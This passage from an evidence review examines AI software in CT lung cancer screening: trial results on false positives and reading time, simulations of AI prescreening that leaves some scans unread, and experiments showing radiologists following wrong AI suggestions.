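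Risk scores can also improve doctors' judgement of nodules already found. *AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules* (Ridley, 2022) describes an experiment in which six radiologists and six pulmonologists estimated the cancer risk of 300 nodules. They then saw a score from 1 to 10 from Optellum's software and could revise their estimates. Their AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Part of the gain might have come from considering each case twice, since the readers gave their second estimate straight after the first. Each scan contained one nodule to assess, so the experiment did not test whether the software helps radiologists find nodules.

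### Why many products increase the number of positive screens

Geppert and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six commercial products, covering 19,770 people, and judged all 11 to be at high risk of bias. When trained radiologists used the software, their sensitivity rose and their specificity generally fell. In the two-country experiment, however, specificity rose and sensitivity stayed the same.

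Three of the studies compared Lung-RADS categories with and without AI, and in each one readers put more nodules in categories 3 and 4 with AI. The shares were 66% with AI against 53% without it in the first study, 55% against 50% in a study of scans chosen mainly for subsolid nodules, and 34.2% against 28.5% in the experiment with the Korean VUNO product. None of these comparisons used a reference standard, so they cannot show whether the additional nodules were cancers.

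In the first of those studies, the researchers selected 160 scans so that 75% were in category 3 or higher. The software therefore moved readers closer to the categories used to select the scans. It may have helped them apply the Lung-RADS rules more faithfully, but most nodules in category 3 or higher are harmless, so following the rules more closely can still produce more false positives.

Other comparisons in the review did check for cancer. In a before-and-after study in the Korean national screening project, radiologists read scans from 1,821 people without AI and from 4,666 people after the project introduced Coreline Soft's software. Sensitivity was about 3 percentage points higher with the software and specificity about 8 points lower. These were real clinical readings, but both the people screened and the readers differed between the two periods. In a laboratory experiment with 12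 general radiologists and a different product, sensitivity rose by 15 points and specificity fell by 6.

Geppert and colleagues used these two studies to estimate what would happen if a million people attended screening and 0.5% of them had lung cancer. The figures from the Korean project imply 150 additional cancers found and 79,600 additional people without cancer sent for follow-up, or about 530 false positives for each additional cancer. The laboratory figures imply 750 additional cancers and 59,700 additional false positives, or about 80 for each additional cancer. Per 1,000 people screened, the software would add about 60 to 80 false positives and find less than one more cancer. They call these figures illustrative because they combine different products with a prevalence from the NELSON trial.

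The type of software may explain why specificity fell in these studies but rose in the two-country experiment. The products that Geppert and colleagues reviewed detect and measure nodules, which can raise the category. The Google software estimated the risk of cancer and marked nothing on scans it classified as negative, so it could give radiologists a reason not to recall someone. The difficult scans in the Google experiment may also have contributed, because unaided readers made many false-positive calls that could be corrected. In either case, the gain in specificity from a risk score does not transfer to a product that only detects and measures nodules.

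The most recent meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), examined the detection of nodules rather than cancers. AI-assisted readers detected 1.39 times as many of the nodules present as unaided readers did (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79), and their sensitivity was 14 percentage points higher.

The pooled figure comes from only three of the review's seven studies. The seven were published between 2010 and 2022, and the review accepted older detection software as well as deep learning. I², a standard measure of disagreement between studies, was 95% for the ratio, which is very high, but only 47% for the difference in percentage points. This is probably partly because unaided sensitivity varied so widely, from 20.9% to more than 73% across the seven studies. A 14-point gain is a 67% increase from the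 lowest of those levels but only a 19% increase from the highest.

Singh and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI, so the readings were not independent, and the researchers could not correct for this using the published data.

False positives per scan increased by 0.05 to 1.86 in four of the five studies that reported them. The researchers did not pool these results because four of the studies gave no standard deviations. Many of the additional true nodules would not matter in screening, because the analysis includes nodules of 5 mm or less.

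### The randomised trial of 911 people

*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of AI assistance during routine work at one hospital. The researchers enrolled people who had LDCT as part of a health check-up between May and September 2025, and randomly assigned each person's scan to be read with or without AI. One of ten thoracic radiologists interpreted each scan and reported only nodules of 4 mm or more. AuntMinnie identifies the hospital as Seoul National University Hospital and the software as a Coreline Soft product that detects, classifies and measures nodules.

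| Outcome | Without AI (464 people) | With AI (447 people) | Difference per 1,000 people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% | 203 more | 0.002 |
| Positive screen | 10.3% | 16.9% | 66 more | 0.03 |
| Follow-up LDCT recommended | 7.4% | 15.3% | 79 more | 0.04 |
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | About 4 hours more in total | 0.23 |
| Lung cancer diagnosed | None | None | None | Not applicable |

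If a service screened 1,000 similar people, 169 would have a positive screen with AI and 103 without it. With AI, radiologists would recommend a follow-up LDCT for 153 people instead of 74. These were secondary outcomes in a trial designed primarily to measure reading time.

The trial's abstract does not include the method for calculating the p-values, but the researchers appear to have made an adjustment. A simple comparison gives p-values of about 0.004 for positive rates and 0.0002 for follow-up recommendations, while the reported values are 0.03 and 0.04. Five of the six percentages for nodules, positive screens and follow-up also do not correspond to a whole number of people. For example, 75 out of 447 people is 16.8% and 76 is 17.0%, so the reported 16.9% is probably an estimate from a statistical model.

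The most likely reason for using a statistical model is that only ten radiologists read all the scans. Two readings by the same radiologist tend to be more alike than two by different radiologists, and a few radiologists who report every small nodule could shift the results. A model that allows for this gives larger p-values. The simplest correction for testing several outcomes would not explain the figures, because it multiplies every p-value by the same number. Calculated back from p = 0.03, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 126 additional positive screens per 1,000 people. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software increased positive screens, but it leaves the size of the increase very uncertain.

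The trial also has limits that no adjustment can remove: it took place at a single hospital, and the radiologists knew which scans came with AI. The participants had arranged their own health check-ups and did not have to meet the age and smoking criteria of a screening programme. In *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*, Murphy describes them as patients undergoing lung cancer screening, which could lead a reader to overestimate their risk. The two studies from working clinics, this trial and the Korean before-and-after study, both used Coreline Soft software, so their results may not predict the effect of another company's product.

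### Earlier detection or more false positives

Doctors diagnosed no lung cancer in either group during a median follow-up of about seven months. Some of the additional positive screens could still be early cancers. Seven months allows only one follow-up scan of a category 3 nodule, and a slow-growing subsolid cancer could look unchanged on that scan and remain undiagnosed for years.

The trial was also far too small to show a difference in cancers found. With no diagnoses among 447 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per 1,000. Even the more favourable of Geppert and colleagues' estimates implies only 0.75 additional cancers per 1,000 people, or about a third of one cancer among 447. The lack of diagnoses is therefore not evidence that the software fails to find cancers.

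Alternatively, the additional positive screens could all be false positives. The participants were at lower risk than people in a screening programme, and the software in the Brazilian study by dos Santos and colleagues also classified far more scans as positive than the radiologists did.

Most of the additional positives must have been false. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 participants had lung cancer, as in Geppert and colleagues' calculation, and that unaided radiologists would have missed every one. At most five of the 66 additional positive screens could then be cancers, and at least 61 would be false positives. Even with 19 cancers per 1,000, the median in the Lung-RADS studies that Mao and colleagues pooled, at least 47 of the 66 would be false.

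A service that adopts similar software should therefore plan for more follow-up scans in people without cancer. It remains unknown whether the extra positives include enough early cancers to justify those scans. An extra 65 scans per 1,000 people might well be worthwhile if the software found one more curable cancer, but would be hard to defend if it found none.

### Reading time when radiologists read every scan

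Radiologists usually read faster with AI in laboratory studies, but not in the randomised trial.

| Study | Setting | Reading time without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, Japanese readers | Laboratory | 14 seconds (8%) shorter with AI |
| Schroeder and colleagues, reported by Yee | Laboratory | Mean 133 and 115.9 seconds |
| Experiment with 160 scans, in Geppert and colleagues | Laboratory | Median 160 and 86 seconds |
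| Experiment with 12 general radiologists, in Geppert and colleagues | Laboratory | Mean 132.3 and 98.0 seconds |
| Hwang and colleagues | Clinic, randomised | 172 and 187 seconds, not a significant difference |

The researchers in Seoul suggested two reasons why the software did not save time, according to AuntMinnie. It was not smoothly integrated with the hospital's image viewer, and radiologists may examine the output more carefully when it affects a real patient. The software may also have created more work. With AI, radiologists reported nodules in 203 more people per 1,000, and each nodule takes time to check and describe.

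Practice may also have exaggerated some of the reductions in reading time measured in the laboratory. The 12 general radiologists read every scan without AI first and with AI some weeks later, so they had more practice by the time they used the software. In the experiment with 160 scans, the readers used AI for half of the scans in each session, so practice is less likely to explain the difference between 160 and 86 seconds.

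It also matters whether a radiologist reads the scan alone before checking the software's marks or sees the marks from the start. In Singh and colleagues' review, checking the marks afterwards added an average of 78 seconds, although the confidence interval ran from a saving of 58 seconds to an increase of 213. The review included only two studies of marks shown from the start, and the confidence interval was too wide to be useful.

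Hall (2026) reports a much larger time saving from a before-and-after study of 39,323 chest CT examinations, in which median reporting time fell by more than three minutes after AI was introduced. That is longer than a whole unaided reading in the Seoul trial, so the radiologists must have been doing a different task, and a screening service cannot expect the same saving. Other changes between the two periods may also have shortened reporting times.

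A service should also count the reading time for follow-up scans. If 79 more people per 1,000 each return for one scan that takes 187 seconds to read, radiologists have about four more hours of work, in addition to any change in the time they spend on the first scan. In simulations cited by Sakoda and Henderson, prescreening was the only arrangement that reduced both reading time and recalls.

### What a decisive trial would measure

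A trial that could settle the question would follow everyone for several years, including people with negative screens. The first outcome would be the number of cancers found, but this number alone would not be enough because it would count overdiagnosis as a success. Overdiagnosis is the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm.

Cancer stage and the number of interval cancers would help to distinguish useful detection from overdiagnosis. If the software helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have more early-stage cancers at first, followed by fewer interval cancers and fewer advanced cancers at later screens. If it mainly finds harmless cancers, early-stage diagnoses will rise without a later fall in advanced ones. More interval cancers in the AI group would suggest that radiologists were missing tumours the software had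 not marked.

The trial would also have to count harms, including extra scans, biopsies of benign nodules, operations on people who turn out not to have cancer, and complications. Recall rates alone are not enough, because an extra LDCT is a much smaller burden than surgery.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 people have lung cancer, and that radiologists find 80% of the cancers unaided and 95% with AI. This 15-point gain in sensitivity is the largest for cancer in Geppert and colleagues' review. A trial would need about 120,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 19 cancers per 1,000 people, it would need about 32,000 in each group. A smaller gain would require more people.

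At least two randomised trials are planned or under way, and both are much smaller than this. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Performance and Healthcare Costs*, a Guangzhou Medical University trial listed as enrolling on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, compares AI-assisted with manual reading in 7,294 people. It assigns each community health centre to one method. According to TrialX, participants are aged 45 to 74 and must be willing to take part in long-term follow-up. Three expert radiologists set the reference standard, so the trial can show whether AI helps the centres' readers match experts but not whether it prevents advanced cancers. If 5 in 1,000 participants have lung cancer, each group will contain about 18 people with the disease.

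The second trial, at Taipei Veterans General Hospital, has more relevant outcomes but fewer participants. Its primary outcomes are lung cancer diagnoses after one, three and five years, and the share of positive screens that prove not to be cancer within six months (Syfrah, 2025). Lung cancer deaths are a secondary outcome. The trial had not started recruiting in December 2025 and is due to finish in December 2031. It plans to enrol 1,120 people, some from routine health check-ups. If 5 in every 1,000 have lung cancer, each group would include about three people with the disease.

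## Deciding which scans the radiologist still reads

AI assistance on every scan may save little reading time, so a programme short of radiologists might want them to read fewer scans. However, radiologists can't correct the software's mistakes on scans they don't read, so those mistakes remain until the next screen or until the person develops symptoms.

### Five ways to divide the reading

| Arrangement | Who reads which scans | What a person has no chance to catch |
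|---|---|---|
| AI as assistant | A radiologist reads every scan with the software's output available | Nothing, because a radiologist sees every scan |
| AI as backup | A radiologist reads every scan alone, then rereads those where the software suggests a missed finding | Nothing, although a nodule that both miss gets no second look |
| AI as prescreener | Radiologists read only the scans that the software flags | Any cancer or other disease on a scan that the software calls negative |
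| AI in place of one of two readers | One radiologist and the software read every scan, and another radiologist can settle disagreements | Nothing, but a cancer that the remaining radiologist and the software both miss has no other reader |
| Radiographer with AI | A radiographer reads every scan with the software, and a radiologist reads those the radiographer refers | Nothing, but no radiologist sees the scans that the radiographer calls negative |

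Researchers often call the assistant a concurrent reader, the backup a second reader and the prescreener a first reader. The review *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* notes that a first reader needs the highest accuracy of the three because nobody checks its negative results. In the other two arrangements, a person could in principle catch every error, but whether they do depends partly on the order in which they see the images and the software's marks.

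Replacing one of two readers only makes sense where two people already read each scan. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening (UKLS) trial, for example, a radiologist at a local site read each scan and another at a central site then read it independently, as *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* explains.

The closest test of such a replacement used Japanese chest X-rays. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI models detected between 62.5% and 77.3% of the abnormalities in 1,847 examinations, compared with 59.3% for the human first readers. The researchers chose examinations that the two-reader system had already marked as suspicious, so the second reader had presumably found much of what the first missed. If a programme replaces one reader with AI, the remaining radiologist can still catch missed abnormalities this way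 only by reading every scan. The study was retrospective, and its detection rates do not apply to CT.

Radiographers, who normally operate the scanner, have done worse than radiologists even when using AI. Geppert and colleagues describe a British study in which two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT read 735 screening scans with MeVis software. They detected and correctly categorised 71% of actionable nodules, compared with 91% for experienced radiologists working without AI. Their specificity was 92%, against 97% for the radiologists. The radiologists followed British Thoracic Society guidance in 71.6% of their decisions, and the two radiographers in 39.7% and 60.7% of theirs.

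The radiographers were faster, with median times of 3 and 5 minutes against 10 for the radiologists, but they read in a laboratory while the radiologists read in a clinic. The comparison also favoured the radiologists because their own reports formed part of the reference standard. Radiographers with proper training in chest CT might do considerably better, so the study is mainly a warning against substituting software for training.

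### The 2025 simulation

Meesun Lee of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues compared AI as assistant, backup and prescreener on scans from 366 people in a 2017 screening trial. According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, one of five readers interpreted each scan twice, once with Monitor Corporation's LuCAS-Plus software and once without it. The software marks nodules and proposes a Lung-RADS category, but doesn't give a cancer risk score. The researchers then reconstructed what would have happened with the AI in each role.

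Hall (2025) reported in *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* that prescreening had a specificity of 90.3%, slightly higher than for radiologists alone, and a recall rate of 20.8%, slightly lower. Mean reading time fell from 164 to 143 seconds per scan with prescreening. It was 161 seconds with AI as assistant and 225 seconds with AI as backup. Backup took longer because the software proposed a higher category than the radiologist on 38.8% of scans, and each of these needed another reading.

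Sensitivity for nodules in category 3 or higher was 62.9% with prescreening, 64.8% with the assistant and 66.4% with the backup. Only the backup was significantly more sensitive than radiologists alone. Prescreening showed no significant loss of sensitivity, but a study of this size could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points. The sample also included too few cancers to compare how many each arrangement would find.

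The design of prescreening partly explains the result. If radiologists read the flagged scans exactly as they would have without the software, prescreening can only remove positive results, so recalls and sensitivity can only fall or stay the same. Lee and colleagues weighed these two effects using net benefit, a measure that credits cancers found and subtracts a penalty for false positives. Only prescreening scored higher than radiologists alone. The assistant and the backup increased recalls without identifying any more people with cancer.

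The simulation assumes that radiologists would behave the same way under prescreening as they did in the reading sessions. In practice, they would know that the software had flagged every scan they read, and might become more suspicious or slower. The study also came from a single centre, tested one product, gave readers no earlier scans for comparison and included only eight women.

The software ruled out only 56 of 366 scans (15.3%). Large savings would require it to rule out far more, and the risk of doing so would depend on what those additional scans show.

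### What the software would have ruled out in European trials

Several European studies have run software over existing screening scans to see which ones a radiologist could have skipped. They mostly use a threshold of 100 mm³, the volume of a sphere about 5.8 mm across. If the software finds no nodule with a solid part of at least that size, the scan is classified as negative and goes unread. A scan counts as missed if the software classifies it as negative but an expert panel finds a nodule above the threshold, and as over-called if the software classifies it as positive but the panel finds no such nodule.

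*Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) covers 3,678 first scans from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, a European trial. Coreline Soft's software missed 31 (0.8%) and the radiologists missed 407 (11.1%). Of the 102 people who needed referral, the software would have missed 3 and the radiologists 12.

Most of the radiologists' misses were minor. In 403 of the 407, the nodule was between 100 and 300 mm³, which calls for another scan in three months, and only eight of these people needed a referral after that scan. Catching all 403 would require about 50 extra scans for each additional referral.

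The comparison between three and 12 missed referrals also overstates the benefit of prescreening, because it sets the software alone against radiologists alone, whereas prescreening uses the two in sequence. The software's 31 misses and the radiologists' 407 add up to the study's total of 438, so no scan counts as missed by both. If the radiologists repeated their 12 errors on the flagged scans, the programme would miss 15 referrals instead of 12. It would do better than radiologists alone only if the software's marks helped them correct at least four of those errors. The lack of overlap may also mean that the expert panel examined only scans on which the software and the radiologists disagreed, in which case the count would omit nodules that both missed.

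The UKLS data include confirmed cancers. Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, tested software on 1,252 first scans, of which the expert panel classed 437 as indeterminate or positive. The panel gave one of those two classifications to about 8% of the scans that the software called negative. The software detected all 31 cancers found in that round but measured one below 100 mm³ and called the scan negative. The researchers conclude in their abstract that prescreening "does not lead to missed lung cancers", but under prescreening no radiologist would have read that person's scan. The software flagged 30 of the 31 cancers, a sensitivity of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 83%.

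The same paper estimates a maximum workload reduction of 79%, but the software cannot have ruled out that share of these scans. If it had called 79% negative (about 989 scans) and been right about 92% of them, about 910 scans would have been truly negative, but the panel found only 815. A later analysis of the trial, *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives a more plausible figure. The software flagged 431 people (34%), so radiologists could have skipped about 66% of the scans. It flagged only 24 people (1.9%) solely because of harmless nodules beside a fissure, so these nodules added little work.

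Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give the clearest counts of over-calls in *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI*. They compared an AI prototype from Coreline Soft with five experienced radiologists on ultra-low-dose scans from 283 people in Moscow, all with at least one solid nodule. An expert panel put the largest nodule at 100 mm³ or more in 83 people and below that in the other 200.

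| Reader | Missed scans | Over-called scans |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 53 |
| Radiologist 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Radiologist 2 | 11 | 25 |
| Radiologist 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Radiologist 4 | 22 | 6 |
| Radiologist 5 | 35 | 15 |

The software missed fewer scans than four of the five radiologists but over-called more than twice as many as any of them. Many of its over-calls probably came from outlines that included a vessel or part of the chest wall. In a prescreening arrangement, over-calls add reading time, but a radiologist can correct them. No radiologist would read the eight scans the software missed. In four of those, it measured the solid part correctly and only mislabelled the nodule as part-solid, so a different rule for part-solid nodules could have flagged them.

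This study cannot show how many cancers prescreening would miss, because the researchers excluded anyone who developed lung cancer within two years. Its estimate that workload could fall by 77.4% to 86.7% is also optimistic. For this calculation, the researchers doubled the sample by adding 283 people without nodules and assumed the software would make no false marks on their scans. The upper figure also excludes the 53 over-calls they observed. One author was a director and shareholder of Coreline Soft.

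*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested a different product, from Siemens Healthineers, on the first scans of 990 women. The software missed a relevant lesion in 23 cases and put six more in too low a category, for a sensitivity of 86%. None of the 29 cases was among the cancers treated by the end of the study period, and all 29 counted as negative under the 2025 European criteria. The software correctly classified 489 scans (49%) as negative.

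Filters based on Lung-RADS categories give similar savings. In the Brazilian study by dos Santos and colleagues, such a filter would have left 65% of the scans unread, including the 11 that only the radiologists called positive. In *Potential for AI as First Reader in Lung Cancer Screening*, Leuzzi (2025) estimates from 4,104 Italian scans that workload would fall by 74.7%, and describes the software's accuracy for cancer as comparable with that of radiologists. The conference summary does not give the number of cancers on the scans that would have gone unread.

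Nearly all these results are for first scans, and a threshold that works for those may be too high for scans a year later. Under the v2022 rules, a new solid nodule of 5 mm is category 3, but its volume is only about 65 mm³, so a 100 mm³ threshold would leave the scan unread. For follow-up scans, the software also has to measure growth. *AI performance for nodule volume doubling time in the follow up* reports that software missed one of 11 growing nodules on three-month scans in the UKLS trial, while individual human readers missed between two and seven. This is encouraging, but 11 nodules are too few to justify leaving follow-up scans unread.

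### A worked example with 10,000 scans

This example uses assumed numbers, though the studies above suggest they are realistic. A programme scans 10,000 people, of whom 100 have lung cancer. The software rules out 60% of the scans and has a sensitivity of 97% for cancer. Radiologists read the remaining 4,000 scans, including 97 with cancer. The 6,000 unread scans include three with cancer.

If radiologists read every scan and found 96% of cancers, the pooled sensitivity that Mao and colleagues calculated for Lung-RADS, they would miss four of the 100. With prescreening, the total would be the three cancers that prescreening misses plus any that radiologists miss on the 4,000 scans they read, so it may not be lower than four.

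The total number of missed cancers depends on whether the software and the radiologists miss the same ones. If the three that the software rules out are among the four that the radiologists would have missed anyway, the total stays at four. If the radiologists would have found all three, it rises to seven. The table shows the same calculation for other sensitivities, always with 6,000 unread scans and radiologists who would miss four cancers on their own.

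| Software's sensitivity for cancer | Cancers on unread scans | Total cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 4 to 5 |
| 97% | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 to 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 to 14 |
| 83% | 17 | 17 to 21 |

The last row uses the lower end of the confidence interval from the UKLS data. A programme that relied on that study alone could not rule out that the filter would miss 17 cancers instead of three. These totals assume the software does not help radiologists with the scans they do read. If its marks helped them find two of the four cancers they would otherwise miss, each total would fall by up to two.

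When cancer is this rare, sensitivity is much more informative than negative predictive value (the share of negative scans that are truly free of cancer), which vendors may prefer to quote. In this example, the negative predictive value is 99.95% when the software's sensitivity is 97%, and still 99.8% when its sensitivity is 90%. Leaving 6,000 randomly chosen scans unread would miss 60 cancers and still give a negative predictive value of 99%.

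Skipping 6,000 scans would save about 270 hours of reading at the unaided average of 164 seconds per scan. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because scans without large nodules tend to be quicker to read.

### The case for leaving scans unread

The strongest reason to let AI filter out some scans before a radiologist reads them is the shortage of radiologists. If a programme cannot read its scans on time or invite everyone who is eligible, the time saved could allow it to find more cancers than the filter misses. AI used as an assistant has not reliably saved that time. In a survey of screening staff, *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 17 of 34 respondents said AI had not changed their workload, and only 11 said it had reduced it.

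Low prevalence also strengthens the case for using AI to filter scans. About 99 in every 100 people in the worked example have no cancer, so most readings cannot benefit the person scanned, at least for lung cancer. Filtering out the most clearly negative scans would let radiologists spend more time on the difficult ones.

Software is also more consistent than a group of radiologists. In the Moscow study, five experienced readers missed between 4 and 35 scans each, so a person's follow-up depended partly on who read the scan. A fixed release of the software applies the same threshold to everyone, but it also repeats the same mistake on every similar scan, whereas different radiologists tend to make different mistakes.

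### The case against

All the lung studies described here that tested prescreening simulated it on scans that radiologists had also read. No patient in these studies received a negative result from software alone, so they cannot show how many interval cancers would follow such results. *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, makes the broader criticism that most validation studies are retrospective and use enriched or controlled datasets.

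Scans can also show abnormalities other than lung nodules. *Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening* cites an analysis of 24,401 first scans from the NLST, in which 3,880 (16%) showed significant findings outside the lungs. At that rate, about 950 of the 6,000 unread scans in the worked example would contain such a finding. Nodule software would not report an enlarged aorta or a tumour in the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), and it may miss a cancer in the wall of an airway.

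It is less clear how much patients would lose. Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of NELSON scans in which looking for findings outside the lungs brought no perceivable advantage. Reporting such findings also leads to further tests. A programme could reasonably decide not to look for some of them, but it should decide this openly and tell participants, since many will assume a doctor has looked at their scan. Whether the law allows a scan to go unread by a radiologist is a separate question.

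Prescreening also removes the easiest check on the software. When radiologists read every scan, they will notice if the software starts missing nodules after an update or a change of scanner. If they see only flagged scans, they may notice an increase in false marks but not in missed nodules. Geppert and colleagues warn that companies update their products periodically, so an evaluation may be out of date by the time it is published.

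Reading a random sample of the unread scans would help, but it would find very few cancers. In the worked example, a 5% sample is 300 scans, with an expected 0.15 cancers among them, and only 0.5 even if the software's sensitivity fell to 90%. The programme would have to count missed nodules instead. If 8% of the unread scans contained a missed nodule above the threshold, as in the UKLS data, the sample would include about 24 such scans, enough to reveal a large change.

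### Evidence from a mammography trial

The nearest evidence from a randomised trial comes from breast screening in Sweden. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

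Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 cm or spread further (38 compared with 48). This is much stronger evidence than a simulation because the researchers followed women whose mammograms were handled under the new arrangement.

However, a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test prescreening. The software's risk score determined only whether a second radiologist read the mammogram too. The equivalent in lung screening would be a programme with two readers that drops to one for low-risk scans. A programme with a single reader could not drop a reader without leaving those scans unread by any radiologist.

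Unlike a mammogram, which shows little besides the breast, a chest CT also includes the heart, the large vessels and part of the upper abdomen, and these go unexamined if a negative software result means that no radiologist reads the scan. Lung screening also sends many people for a follow-up scan because of a small nodule that is probably harmless, so the software has to sort a large group of borderline cases as well as find cancers. Good results for breast software therefore cannot establish how many lung cancers a different product would miss on scans that no radiologist reads.

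## What radiologists do when the software is wrong

A radiologist who reads every scan can correct the software's mistakes. To find out how often radiologists do this, researchers have shown them wrong output, often deliberately. The radiologists usually made more mistakes on those cases than when they read alone, and in some experiments their accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. Most of these studies used mammograms or chest X-rays and included far more software errors than a working product should make. They show that wrong output can mislead experienced radiologists, but not how often that happens in lung screening.

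### Wrong categories on mammograms

Breast radiologists report under BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's equivalent of Lung-RADS for the breast. As in Lung-RADS, the category guides the patient's next step, so an experiment with BI-RADS is the closest test so far of how radiologists respond to a wrong Lung-RADS category. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms while a screen displayed a category attributed to an AI system, which was in fact simulated. According to Medical Xpress' *AI bias may impair radiologist accuracy on mammogram* (2023), the suggestions were correct on all ten training cases, which gave the readers reason to trust them, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

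Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by level of experience:

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still chose the wrong category in over half of the cases where the software suggested a wrong one.

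A wrong Lung-RADS category may be easier to catch than a wrong BI-RADS category, because Lung-RADS often depends on a measurement and BI-RADS depends more on how a finding looks. If the software proposes 4A for a 7 mm solid nodule on a first scan, a radiologist who checks the diameter can see the mistake. In lung screening, the closest equivalent to a BI-RADS error is probably a wrong nodule type, such as a part-solid nodule that the software labels solid.

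Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided arm, so some of the 12 cases may have been hard enough for readers to get wrong without the software. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes an experiment on lung tissue slides, shows how much this can matter. The software displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. The pathologist changed from a correct diagnosis to the software's wrong one in only the other 12.

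A larger experiment, with Dratsch among the researchers, gave similar results. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran, to categorise each breast on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, six of them by a single category. Readers chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They had to click to see a suggestion and skipped it in 16% of tasks, but those readings are not a fair unaided baseline because the readers chose which suggestions to skip.

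Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of the software's categories by one step, to make the errors plausible. Radiologists followed the wrong category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and gave up a correct first answer in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards. Wrong advice therefore changed many answers that would otherwise have been right, though less often than the results of Dratsch and colleagues might suggest.

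### Wrong results on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, which are much simpler images than those used in lung screening. Six radiologists read 90 frontal X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions, each X-ray was labelled "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

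The three sessions with AI differed in how the researchers presented the result. They told the radiologists that the result would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the label was "abnormal".

| Condition | Cancers missed among the four labelled normal | False positives among the eight labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
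| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model and are based on few readings. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realised the cover story was false, which left five radiologists and only 20 readings of the four mislabelled cancers in each condition. A rate of 33.0% is six or seven missed cancers, compared with at most one without AI. The difference is still large, and differences between radiologists cannot explain it because the same radiologists read the same X-rays each time.

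The effects of record-keeping and the box are much less certain. Keeping the result on file raised false positives by 5.5 percentage points, or about two readings out of 40 (p = 0.03), but the increase in missed cancers was not significant (p = 0.13). With the box, radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers (p = 0.04), although the software had labelled those X-rays normal and so drew no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the readers effort, leaving more for the unmarked ones. But the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement. The paper's summary also states that the box reduced false positives, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

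The four mislabelled cancers were easy to detect, since the radiologists had missed almost none of them unaided. Real software may be more likely to miss tumours that radiologists also find difficult. Radiologists' unaided accuracy on those tumours is already lower and has less room to fall, so planted errors could overstate the harm from real ones.

### Errors made by real software

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), a mammography experiment, avoided this problem by using a commercial product's own mistakes. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked.

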